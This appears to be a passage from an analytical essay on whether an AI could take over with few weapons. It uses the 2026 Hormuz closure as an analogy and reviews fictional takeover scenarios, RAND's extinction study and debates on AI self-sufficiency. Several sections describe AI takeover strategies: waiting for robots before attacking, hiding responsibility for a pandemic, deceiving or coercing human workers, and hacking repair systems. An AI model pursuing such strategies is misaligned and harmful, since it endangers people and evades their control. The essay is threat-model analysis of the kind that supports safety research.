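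Insurance was one reason. Shipowners pay an extra premium, a percentage of the ship's value, to enter a war zone. Mondaq (2026) puts the premium for Hormuz at 0.125 to 0.25 percent before the crisis, or at most $250,000 for a ship worth $100 million. By March it was about 5 percent, according to Claims Journal (2026), which would be $5 million for the same ship and a single voyage. A broker quoted by Outlook India gave rates of 7.5 to 10 percent in July, implying about $21 million for a large oil tanker. (In November the acting US Navy secretary told the Senate that insuring one crossing now cost $64 million, but didn't explain the figure.)

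The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents insurers in the London market, said in March that ships had stopped moving through the strait because their owners and captains thought the danger to crews was too great. It denied the common early claim that insurers had closed the strait by cancelling their cover. In its survey, 88 percent of the insurers who responded were still willing to cover ships against war risks. The association has an interest in defending its members, and Mondaq reports that some insurers did suspend or restrict liability cover. But Claims Journal found that few owners were asking for insurance in March, which would be odd if a lack of cover had been the main obstacle.

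Insurers and owners therefore seem to have increased the effect of the attacks. Insurers charged every ship more because a few were at risk, and many owners decided that no likely profit was worth risking their crews' lives. Both were responding sensibly to danger, not acting for Iran, but together they kept away far more ships than Iran could have sunk.

Shipowners later sent ships back by the same reasoning. Few were willing to send tankers into the Gulf, so those who did could charge much more. Large tankers sailing from the Middle East to China were earning nearly $1.4 million a day by late October, more than 12 times the pre-war rate, according to EnterpriseAM's *Recovering oil flows ease physical prices, while escalation fears lift futures* (2026). At that rate, about 15 days' earnings would pay the $21 million premium implied in July. Insurers had also expanded their cover. Lloyd's'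 *Launch of new marine war risk consortium* (2026) announced up to $200 million of additional cover for damage to ships and up to another $200 million for liability.

One research institute counted 28 attacks on shipping in October, the most in any month since the war began. Yet crude oil shipments through the strait averaged 11.7 million barrels a day that month, about 82 percent of the pre-war level and up from less than 1 million in April. Fear had multiplied the effect of each attack in March, but by October it was deterring much less oil traffic.

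### How the oil got out again

Exporters also relied less on the strait. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent more oil through existing pipelines to ports outside it. The share of the region's crude that avoided Hormuz rose from 17 percent before the war to 40 percent in September, according to Kpler's figures in Gulf News' *24.6 million barrels of oil per day*. Some large tankers shuttled oil a short distance through the strait and pumped it into other ships offshore. This helps explain why the oil flow recovered to 82 percent while the number of ships of all kinds remained about 65 percent down.

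By October, total exports across all routes had passed their pre-war level, though Kpler said the pre-war route itself had not recovered. Kpler counted 24.6 million barrels a day of all types of oil in the week to 18 October, against 23.3 million before the war. Neither figure includes exports from Iran, which an American blockade had largely stopped.

Attacks on the new routes didn't undo this. Strikes shut Saudi Arabia's bypass pipeline on 11 September, but it was working again by 22 September, according to The Straits Times' *Mid-East oil exports exceeded pre-Iran war levels*. Exporters used other routes in the meantime. Gulf News' *Middle East oil exports top pre-war levels* (2026) describes two other disruptions that the rebuilt system survived, though the offshore transfers add time and cost.

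Shipments of liquefied natural gas through the strait fell from 11 billion cubic feet a day in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.8 billion a year later, and recovered only to 1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The closure wasn't the only cause, because Iranian strikes had also damaged Qatar's gas plants. Still, the contrast with oil is what we would expect from Olson's argument, since oil exporters had alternatives they could expand and most gas exporters didn't.

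The recovery in oil may not last. The Business Times' *Oil settles US$2 per barrel lower as market weighs mounting supply* (2026) reported that oil flows from the Gulf in November were more than 80 percent of the pre-war level, on a different measure from Kpler's. It also reported that the US emergency oil reserve had fallen to its lowest level since 1982, which leaves the country less oil to soften another shock. But Brent was down to $92.94 on 3 December, and the International Energy Agency expected supply to exceed demand again before the end of the year.

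### What the closure won for Iran

The closure worked well as denial for about half a year. Iran kept billions of barrels of oil from passing through the strait while facing a much stronger navy and air force. The closure was less effective as coercion. On 17 June the United States signed a memorandum with Iran to end the war and the blockades. Pressure from oil prices may have encouraged this, though American forces had also used up large numbers of missiles. The agreement broke down three weeks later, after Iran struck more ships. By early December, clashes over the strait were the most intense since the summer, according to The Straits Times' *Oil rises for third day on report of intensified Hormuz clashes* (2026).

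One difficulty was that closing Hormuz did most of its harm to countries other than the United States, which Iran was trying to pressure. In Veetil and Vemmarath's model, a closure costs the economies that mainly sell through the strait four to five times as much, relative to their size, as those that mainly buy through it, and the Gulf exporters lose more than a tenth of their output. Americans paid more for petrol, but the United States also produces a great deal of oil, and its government could bear the cost for longer than Iran may have hoped. It also retaliated with a blockade that took about 2 million barrels a day of Iranian oil off the market.

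Iran also needed far more than 177 weapons to do this. It had a long coast beside the strait, hundreds of small boats, stocks of missiles and drones, and forces that could keep launching attacks while American aircraft bombed them. It had to keep attacking for months because traffic began to recover as shipowners got used to the danger. An attacker with 177 weapons and none of these other resources would probably have kept ships away for a while and then lost control of the strait.

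### Striking many nodes at once

An AI trying to take over could strike many nodes in many countries on the same day, which no government has tried. This could make substitution much harder. Gulf exporters recovered because their pipelines still worked and the rest of the world could send tankers, reserves and spare parts. Recovery would take longer if the attacker disabled the alternatives too, or if every country needed the same spare parts at once.

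It is less clear that the damage would suddenly become much worse than the sum of its parts. Veetil and Vemmarath also modelled closing several shipping routes together, and found that this cost about as much as the total from closing each one separately, or somewhat less where two routes served the same cargo. Their model covers trade and assumes that governments and repair crews keep functioning, so it can't rule out a wider collapse.

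The number of weapons needed again depends on repair time. Suppose an AI wanted to keep 50 nodes out of action for a year, and half of its attempts succeeded. If people could repair each node in a month, the AI would need about 1,200 attempts. If repairs took longer than a year, it would need 100. Defenders would guard what remained after the first day, so fewer attempts would succeed. Slowing repairs might help an AI more than making more weapons. For instance, it could hack the systems that crews use to order parts and coordinate their work.

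The AI also couldn't count on fear to deter people as much as it did at Hormuz. A tanker owner can keep a ship in port and lose only money, and many did so until the pay improved. Engineers trying to restore power to their own cities during an attack on humanity would have much stronger reasons to accept a 3 percent risk of being hit. The data centres the AI ran on would also need electricity and repairs from some of the same networks it was trying to break.

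## How many weapons AI takeover scenarios call for

Detailed takeover scenarios vary in how the AI keeps its data centres running after an attack. In nearly all of them, the AI has some kind of industry as well as weapons, but they differ on whether the industry or the attack comes first.

These scenarios are fiction, so they can't show that a takeover would work. A critical essay, *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables and gives one of its three parts to a story about an imaginary AI. But a scenario's writer has to decide what the AI needs, how much of it, and who does the work, which a more abstract argument can leave out. The scenarios also assume very capable AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that the systems it assessed couldn't make humanity lose control.

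### Robots first, then the attack

AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company keeps using an AI that has developed goals of its own. By late 2027 this AI could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it waits. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that humans still have more physical power at this point, including nuclear weapons, and that the AI loses almost nothing by waiting a few years.

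In 2028 the United States and China, each on the advice of its own AI, set up special economic zones to arm against each other. Investors supply trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move in to build the factories, and the AI directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. If that rate doubled every year, the zones would make about 32 million more by the middle of 2030.

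In AI 2027, the AI attacks with only a dozen biological weapons, but by then there are tens of millions of robots. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a critical reply, quotes the passage, in which the AI releases the weapons and sends drones after the few survivors. The summary of AI 2027 also has the AI attack once it has enough robots, then go on industrialising without people.

The reply expresses doubt that the attack would go so smoothly, and raises the question of what would happen if both sides had powerful AI. If the attack went badly, the AI would need its robots for fighting as well as for work. Even in the scenario itself, some military problems might take more than a handful of weapons. One idea in its notes for neutralising an enemy's nuclear submarines calls for perhaps a few thousand underwater drones.

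Alexey Turchin, in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, also puts the robots first. He thinks microscopic self-copying machines would suit an attacker best, because they could spread unnoticed, act quickly and run without people. But many readers find such machines far-fetched, so he asks what an AI could do if they were impossible and the AI itself were only moderately superhuman. His answer has three steps:

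1. The AI takes power in one country, with human help, and rules through human puppets.
2. It builds a robot industry there that can run without people.
3. It attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones.

The robot industry is the hardest part of this plan. Turchin says it would have to grow to about the size of the whole world economy and include its own chip plants, and guesses that this might take around a year. That looks very optimistic, because a country with 2 percent of the world's output would have to double its economy between five and six times in that year to match the rest, or about once every nine weeks. It would also have to keep other governments from noticing and attacking first, and Turchin concedes that hiding so much industry could be difficult.

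Some people think an AI wouldn't need any special weapon. On this view, AI systems that were much better than humans at strategy could win with large numbers of ordinary drones, robots, pathogens and malicious programs. Companies and governments would keep handing more of their economies and armed forces to AI, because each would fear falling behind its rivals. The takeover could succeed even if this took 20 years. People who hold this view think automating the economy would be harder than killing people, and that an AI would want the economy automated because otherwise it would stop when its workers died.

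This account relies least on unproven weapons and most on production. The AI gets its industrial efficiency from people, who build robots because the robots are useful and profitable. But the account assumes that governments keep competing for years without agreeing to stop, and that the AI systems they come to rely on all end up on the same side.

### Attack first, robots later

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Sable, the AI in the book's story, starts a pandemic long before it has robots to replace everyone. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that the disease comes in several waves, which a video version left out.

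According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the world then devotes all its AI chips to running a smaller version of Sable, because it can work out a treatment for each patient. Within six months a tenth of humanity has died, leaving so many jobs empty that nobody resists automation any more. A year later, factories begin making humanoid robots to replace the dead, and they make more as more people die.

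Sable's pandemic kills about 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, and the survivors still run the power stations. The pandemic gives them a reason to build the robots and hand over the chips that Sable needs, but it does not defeat humanity by itself. The plan works only if nobody finds out who caused the disease, since people would be unlikely to give all the world's chips to a known attacker.

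Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tells a more violent story in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*. Clymer calls it a worst nightmare rather than a prediction, and its date for the attack, June 2026, has already passed. The fictional AI develops biological weapons in laboratories whose staff think they work for ordinary start-ups. It also tricks the United States and China into a war that uses up most of their long-range missiles in two weeks.

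Even then, the AI doesn't expect its biological weapons to win by themselves, because some armed forces would survive and hit back. Before attacking, it sets up hidden bases with machinery and military equipment on every major continent. After the attack, human recruits work there on production lines for simple goods such as radios, vaccines and protective suits. Some governments surrender in return for vaccines and crops. Others fight and at first seem to be winning. The AI defeats them because they can't repair or replace their equipment, while its own output of missiles, drones and armed robots keeps rising.

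So an attack with a small quantity of a self-spreading weapon turns into a war of attrition. The AI still has to produce things, but the weapon reduces its enemies' ability to produce them so much that the AI can win with a modest, inefficient industry.

The AI in this story also depends on human workers for about five years. Only 3 percent of humanity is alive by January 2027, and robots don't outnumber human labourers until 2031. One reader objected in a comment that so few people couldn't keep the necessary industry going. The objection seems fair for anything as complicated as chip making. Three percent would still be about 240 million people, far more than most industries employ, but in the story they are hungry and scattered, and many of the specialists would be dead.

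### An army of copies

The Cold Takes essay, which allows for either masses of equipment or a few very powerful weapons, is more specific about the workforce. Karnofsky assumes that training the first AI as capable as a human takes 10^30 computer operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. Whoever trained it could then use the same computing power to run

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of AI work

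which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies working for a year each. That would be around 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The inputs are rough forecasts, and Karnofsky chose them for a case in which such AI arrives around 2036. But the conclusion that there could be a great many copies would survive a large error in either number.

In Karnofsky's essay, the AIs seek a "headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and factories without people switching them off. Human allies could buy or rent it for them. Once established, it might deter attack as a small country does, while the AIs inside earned money, did research and built robots. So the essay allows for a takeover with very few weapons, but the AIs still need chips, a site and usually some human allies before they can make any weapons.

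| Scenario | What the AI needs | Quantity | Who makes it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | Servers and a safe site, then weapons | Hundreds of millions of AI copies; weapons from a few to a great many | AIs, robots and human allies | AIs overpower humanity |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable story | A pathogen, then humanoid robots | A small amount, then enough robots to replace the dead | Factories in an economy short of workers | Robots replace people as more of them die |
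| AI 2027 | Robots and factories, then biological weapons | A million robots a month; a dozen weapons | Human workers under AI direction, then robots | The AI kills everyone and expands into space |
| Clymer | Biological weapons, then conventional weapons and robots | A small amount, then mass production | Unwitting laboratory staff, recruits, then robots | The AI wins a war of attrition and keeps some survivors |
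| Turchin | A robot industry, then several kinds of weapons | An industry about as big as the world economy | Robots in one captured country | The AI attacks every other country |
| Many ordinary weapons | Drones, robots, pathogens and software | Enough to run economies and armies | Companies and governments, willingly | The AI turns the machines on people |

All of these scenarios require more than a few weapons. In AI 2027 and in Clymer's story, a small number of weapons does most of the killing, but robots or human recruits have to do everything else. An AI that attacks before it has robots must keep many people working for it, either by hiding what it did or by making them dependent on it. An AI that builds the robots first avoids this problem, but needs people to tolerate the build-up for years.

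The scenario closest to a takeover with a few weapons alone uses the self-copying machinery that Yudkowsky and Soares describe in their book's online supplement. If a small batch could grow into whatever the AI needed, it would serve as both weapon and industry, and low initial production would not hold the AI back. But this assumes a technology that does the work of factories.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

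*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, starts from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if some people survived and could rebuild.

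Vermeer and colleagues examined three routes to human extinction, beginning with nuclear war. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, it would probably not cause extinction. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. They found no plausible way for an AI to overcome these limits.

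The team took disease more seriously. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An attacker would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent to leave fewer than 5,000. The researchers thought engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone they infected, but isolated communities would shut themselves off. The AI would have to find and kill these people some other way.

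The AI would have to do so while its own support was failing. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the RAND study's judgement that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down." The researchers couldn't determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but they couldn't rule it out.

The last route is deliberate overheating of the planet. Ordinary carbon emissions wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. (A megaton here is a million tons of gas, not a measure of explosive yield.)

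These gases would have to be made in huge quantities, unlike a weapon that works in small numbers. Tesla's Shanghai factory produces about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, according to the notes to AI 2027, and at that rate 300 million tons of gas would take 200 years. An AI would need a huge chemical industry and would have to hide its purpose and its effects on the climate from international monitoring. The study calls mass production of these gases a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, but says it is unclear what part AI would play.

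The only route that the researchers judged physically sufficient is also the one that needs the most output. The nuclear route would not be sufficient, and the disease route needs further attacks after the initial release. The study acknowledges that an attacker could combine methods so that each had to do less. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Vermeer concludes that every route would be immensely hard and that none could cause extinction by accident, but that it isn't absurd to think an AI could succeed.

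The study says an AI would need four capabilities, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- It would have to adopt the goal of causing human extinction.
- It would need control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as nuclear launch systems or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and avoid detection for long enough to succeed.
- It would have to keep operating with no humans to maintain it.

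The list doesn't include efficient weapons production. That seems right for a pathogen, since the attacker needs little of it. But to keep operating without human maintainers, an AI needs power stations, spare parts and eventually chip plants, which take far more industry than making the pathogen.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because people want its benefits and the danger is uncertain. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. These steps would also help against human attackers.

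### Control without extinction

Critics of the RAND study object that an advanced AI needn't limit itself to the three methods the researchers thought of. This is a fair point about the hypothesis, because no number of failed scenarios could prove a claim that a single convincing one would refute. The objection is less useful as evidence of danger, because no one can assess an unknown method.

Their more important objection is that the study uses the wrong test. Conquerors try to show a country that further resistance is hopeless, and they seldom kill everyone in it. In May 1940, the Netherlands, with some 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The dead made up about 0.013 percent of the population, and the same share of humanity today would be roughly a million people. The critics argue that once an AI had control, it could cause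 extinction by any method it chose, with no need to hurry.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) also treats extinction and loss of control as separate events. It sorts expert opinion into broad camps, and its "extinction doctrine" includes people who expect humanity to survive in permanent subjugation, on the grounds that this would be comparably grave and just as irreversible. It also quotes the researcher David Dalrymple, who thought extinction was still 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control might be only one to five years away.

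As the critics say, RAND's result offers little reassurance about takeover, because an AI could fail to kill the last 800,000 people and still rule them. But the Rotterdam figure greatly understates the force needed for control. The raid came on the fifth day of an invasion, when German troops had already reached the city and the Dutch army was close to defeat. Germany was also threatening to bomb Utrecht.

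Deaths alone are a poor predictor of when a country will surrender. The Blitz killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, about 0.09 percent of the population and seven times the Dutch share, but Britain never surrendered. The Tokyo raid of March 1945 killed about 0.13 percent of Japan's population in one night, and Japan fought on for five more months. Neither country had a victorious enemy army on its home islands.

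Germany also needed more than bombs to keep control of the Netherlands. It needed troops and police there for five years, and it relied on Dutch officials, most of whom stayed in their jobs. It used that control to murder about three-quarters of the country's Jews, which supports the critics' warning about what can follow a surrender. The Dutch government carried on the war from London with its navy and colonies until Allied armies drove the Germans out. An AI that defeated every country would have no outside armies to fear, but it would still need something to do the work of the soldiers, police and officials.

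The critics suggest that an AI could hire people, or mislead them so thoroughly that few would resist. If that worked, the AI might need hardly any weapons, but it would depend on very many human helpers. Turchin thinks an AI could rule over people without robots by enslaving them, and could even kill everyone without robots if it didn't mind dying too. He thinks it would need a robot industry only if it wanted to rule a world without humans.

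An AI that seeks only control therefore doesn't have to reach every bunker and remote island, and a few weapons might be enough to frighten governments into an initial surrender. But it would then depend on the people it had just attacked to keep its machines running, even after they realized how much it needed them.

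## Whether lasting control brings the need for industry back

Every AI currently depends on people to run the power stations, replace failed parts and make the chips. If an attack killed or scattered enough of these people, the AI would soon stop working. This dependence is probably the best reason to doubt that an AI could take over with only a few weapons.

### What an AI would need in order to outlive people

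Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, turns the argument into a milestone that people can forecast, the first self-sufficient AI population. Such a population could keep copying itself with no humans left, and it includes the chips, power plants, factories and robots as well as the software. Just to stay switched on, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace this equipment. They could grow for a while by making their software more efficient, but to grow further they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch chips and build more data centres and power stations.

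Cotra concludes that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. RAND's list of four necessary capabilities includes much the same requirement. But Cotra's essay, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, also allows that AIs might take over the world and keep firm control while people still did important physical work. They might even become self-sufficient by tricking or forcing people into building what they lacked. The dependence argument is therefore much stronger against early extinction than against early takeover, and it doesn't apply to an AI that has no wish to survive.

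If people were still running the power stations when they died, even a very capable AI that could run the stations itself might not get enough robots to them in time. Cotra expects only a short gap between AI being able to do such work and actually doing it, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years.

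In January 2026 Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. In their debate, Lee gave it a less than 10 percent chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

### Robot bodies and unwritten knowledge

Lee doubts that robot bodies are anywhere near good enough. The human hand is full of touch sensors, can pick up a delicate object without crushing it, heals when cut, and is cheap to maintain. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery, and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Lee expects companies to keep buying simpler machines that do 95 to 99 percent of a job and hiring a person for the rest. An economy could automate almost everything this way and still stop if there were no people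 to do the remaining work.

He also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. The Soviet Union took five years to transfer one biological weapon to a new plant, even with the weapon's designers there to help.

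Cotra replies that companies will probably have trained AI on this kind of work before any takeover, because chips are scarce and making more of them is very profitable. Cotra also argues that more capable AIs should be able to learn unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and experiments. Lee accepts that building more chip plants would be profitable, but isn't sure that replacing their workers would be, since he assumes the plants have already automated most of the routine tasks.

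Neither forecast rests on much data. Lee is generalising from delivery robots and self-driving cars, and Cotra from the recent progress of AI. Cotra would like someone to record what people and machines each do across the whole supply chain, which would be more informative than either analogy. Her second reply also raises a problem for the AI, because she imagines AIs doing a new job badly at first, and in a chip plant that means low yields.

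### How many people an AI would still need

Self-sufficiency is an extreme standard, so Cotra also proposes weaker ones based on how many people an AI population needs and how skilled they have to be. She guesses that today it needs tens of millions of people. Later, an AI might need only unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions.

Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, if people were willing, which he hopes they wouldn't be. But he rejects Cotra's suggestion that a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots, because somebody has to be at the mine in Chile and somebody else has to crawl under the floor to connect a cable. If machines did 99 percent of the work of 30 million people, the remaining 1 percent would be work for 300,000. The true number could be far higher, because that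 work would be scattered over a great many places that each needed somebody nearby.

The number of people an AI depends on determines what kind of power it needs. An AI that depends on 30 million people has to govern something like a country. If it depends on 1,000, it could perhaps hide them, pay them or threaten them one by one, and a handful of weapons might be enough to protect the arrangement.

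### Where yield starts to matter

An attacker who needs ten working weapons can tolerate a very low manufacturing yield because the waste happens only once, but an AI that wants to stay in control has to keep absorbing that waste.

Suppose it runs on a million chips that last five years each. It needs 200,000 replacements a year. A plant with an 80 percent yield has to start 250,000 chips a year to supply them, and a plant with an 8 percent yield has to start 2.5 million. If S is the number of chips started each year, y the yield and L the average life in years, the number of working chips, N, changes at the rate

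dN/dt = y × S − N/L

and eventually settles at

N = y × S × L

A plant that can start 500,000 chips a year could keep 2 million chips working at the high yield but only 200,000 at the low one. An AI that began with a million chips would grow at the high yield, because the plant would replace chips faster than they wore out. At the low yield, it would have about half as many after five years and would keep shrinking.

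By this formula, doubling the life of each chip helps as much as doubling the yield. An AI could make its chips last longer by running them more gently and keeping them cooler than companies do now, though they would work more slowly.

Low yields compound when a product goes through many steps. If each of ten steps loses a fifth of what enters it, only about 11 percent gets through (0.8^10). An AI that had to learn all ten by trial and error would probably lose more. The wasted units also use up electricity, materials and machine time, so the AI has to maintain more equipment elsewhere.

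Robots have a similar threshold. If the labour of one robot is enough to build r new robots a year, and each lasts L years, their numbers grow only if

r × L > 1

When r is 1, robots that last ten years can multiply quickly, while robots that last one year only replace themselves. If they wore out after a month, each would have to build robots at a rate of twelve a year to keep their numbers steady.

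### Data centres as the AI's own weak point

Attacks shorten the life of equipment too, and large data centres are hard to hide. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* says the Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that the region can survive the loss of one. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates, and banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing service reported disruptions.

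AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that the disruption appeared to stay local and that Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions. But repairs have been slow, and damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers lost data permanently.

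An AI with copies in many places could survive the loss of a few sites in the same way. But data centres built for AI tend to be far larger than the ones Iran hit, and each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion. An AI would therefore lose much more with each site, and it would have to repair the damage with whatever workers and spare parts it still had.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that governments can sabotage one another's AI projects fairly easily, by hacking them or, in extreme cases, bombing data centres. They expect this threat to deter any government from using AI to seek dominance. They write about rivalry between states, but people could use the same methods against an AI that had revealed itself. Weapons that are decisive in small numbers might therefore help the AI's opponents at least as much as the AI. The AI could respond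 by spreading out or moving underground, as officials in the Emirates have considered for new data centres. Either would take a lot of construction, and therefore more industry.

### Keeping people at work

The quickest way for an AI to get an efficient industry is to take over the one that exists. Its chip plants already have good yields and experienced staff, so the AI would not have to learn the work. It might own the companies through front organisations, pay ordinary wages, deceive the workers or threaten them.

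Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even a hostile AI would then have reasons to treat people tolerably. Suppose it can seize everything today and gain A, after which a ruined population yields only a each year. Or it can tax people more lightly and gain T every year. Taxing is better for the AI if

δ × (A − a) ≥ A − T

where δ is how much it values next year's gains compared with this year's. If A is 100, a is 10 and T is 40, the AI prefers to tax whenever δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. If there are several AIs and people can move between them, competition gives each another reason to take less.

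An AI that expects to lose control soon has much less reason to be patient, however long it could live. If it sees a 40 percent chance each year that people or a rival will overthrow it, δ can't be above 0.6, and in this example it seizes everything. The AI's restraint also depends on its needing what people make. Thompson acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover a self-sufficient AI, and suggests that people could pay such an AI to limit the harm it does them. But it is hard to see what they could offer that it couldn't make or take. A patient AI might tax people for years and spend the proceeds on robots to replace them.

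The model also treats human output as a single simple product, zinc. Chip making depends much more than zinc production on whether skilled workers are trying to do it well. A frightened or angry engineer could lower the yield on purpose, and an AI that knew the plant less well than the engineer might not be able to tell sabotage from bad luck. Thompson points out that an AI can't seize goods that people haven't made yet, which gives people some bargaining power if they can agree to withhold their work.

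Forethought estimates that human physical labour could produce about ten times as much under AI direction. This combines a factor of two from better individual work, three from better-run organisations and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. The estimate partly assumes that AI could bring ordinary firms up to the level of the best, which seems optimistic even with willing workers. People would probably produce less after being conquered than they do now.

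Persuasion should therefore give an AI much better industry than coercion would, and it needs fewer weapons.

### Living on stockpiles

An AI could also kill or abandon its workers and run on existing equipment while it learned to make more. If about a fifth of its remaining chips failed each year, a stock 100 times as large as it needed would last a little over 20 years. Unused chips might last longer.

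One version of this idea starts with a single AI as clever as a brilliant human, running on one chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots, after all humans have died. It collects chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each set runs another copy. One robot repairs the other. The AI could run without the electricity grid, because solar panels can work for 30 years and a competent engineer could connect one to a chip and some car batteries. The common objection that grids would fail within days or weeks without their operators therefore applies only to AIs that depend on the grid.

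This seems plausible for a small population of AIs, if a modest number of chips can run an AI this capable and the robots are good enough to begin with. Large data centres would be much harder to keep going, because they need far more power and cooling. The AI would also need to be left alone, because survivors would be collecting the same batteries and panels, and two clumsy robots could not protect much.

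A stockpile is most useful for the things that are hardest to make, and chips are an obvious candidate. In a newsletter about AI, Clark describes a proposal for building a self-sustaining industry on the Moon in six stages. The first stage produces gases, water, crude alloys and solar cells, and only the last makes all electronics locally.

### How fast robots could build more robots

The remaining option is to build a robot industry that can maintain and expand itself. Forethought estimates from two rough calculations that the number of robots might at first double about once a year.

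One estimate uses the output of American manufacturers, who produce about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment. At that rate, they would need roughly two years to produce as much capital as they already have. Forethought then assumes that superhuman management could cut this time by a factor of two to four.

The other calculation is based on how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 worth of work a year would do so in five months. The cost of building new factories raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about one year.

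Forethought puts the initial doubling time at one year but gives "a few years" in a later passage. Without the guess about superhuman management, the first calculation gives about two years. Both calculations assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, yet the second uses the prices of today's much less capable robots. Forethought also warns that some other kind of equipment might improve more slowly than robots and limit overall growth.

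Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses much more detailed data, from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder calculates that such an economy would double about once a year if it made its own robot workers and reinvested nearly all its output, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Forethought credits Binder with suggesting its first method, so this result isn't fully independent support for Forethought's.

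The figure of about a year also applies to an economy that is already fully automated. Binder expects that, starting from today's economy, total output would take several years to double and electricity generation about four years. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. All of this begins only when AI can do the full range of human mental work.

Binder thinks a few jobs that robots can't do would matter less than people expect. If people still had to do one in 20 tasks, everyone whose job had disappeared could move to those tasks, and output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. This makes sense for a peaceful build-up, but after an attack that killed most of the workers, production could stop for lack of people to do even a small share of the tasks.

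The starting number of robots matters too. If an attack left an AI with 10,000 good robots and they doubled every year, it would take ten years to reach 10 million. If a fifth of its remaining chips failed each year, only about a tenth would still work by then. So the AI would need a very large stockpile of chips, a working chip plant well before the end of the decade, or many more robots at the start.

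### Robots at the end of 2026

Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. The number is rising rapidly. Chinese companies shipped 14,400 in 2025, about 80% of the world's total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That implies about 18,000 worldwide. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

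China expects to make more than 100,000 robots this year, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. The difference may come partly from what each count includes, since some companies now sell small personal robots for about $3,000.

If makers ship 50,000 robots in 2026 and double their output every year, they would have built about 25 million by the end of 2034, which is within Cotra's guess of how many people AI needs today. That would fit her ten-year forecast quite well if each robot could do a person's work and lasted for years.

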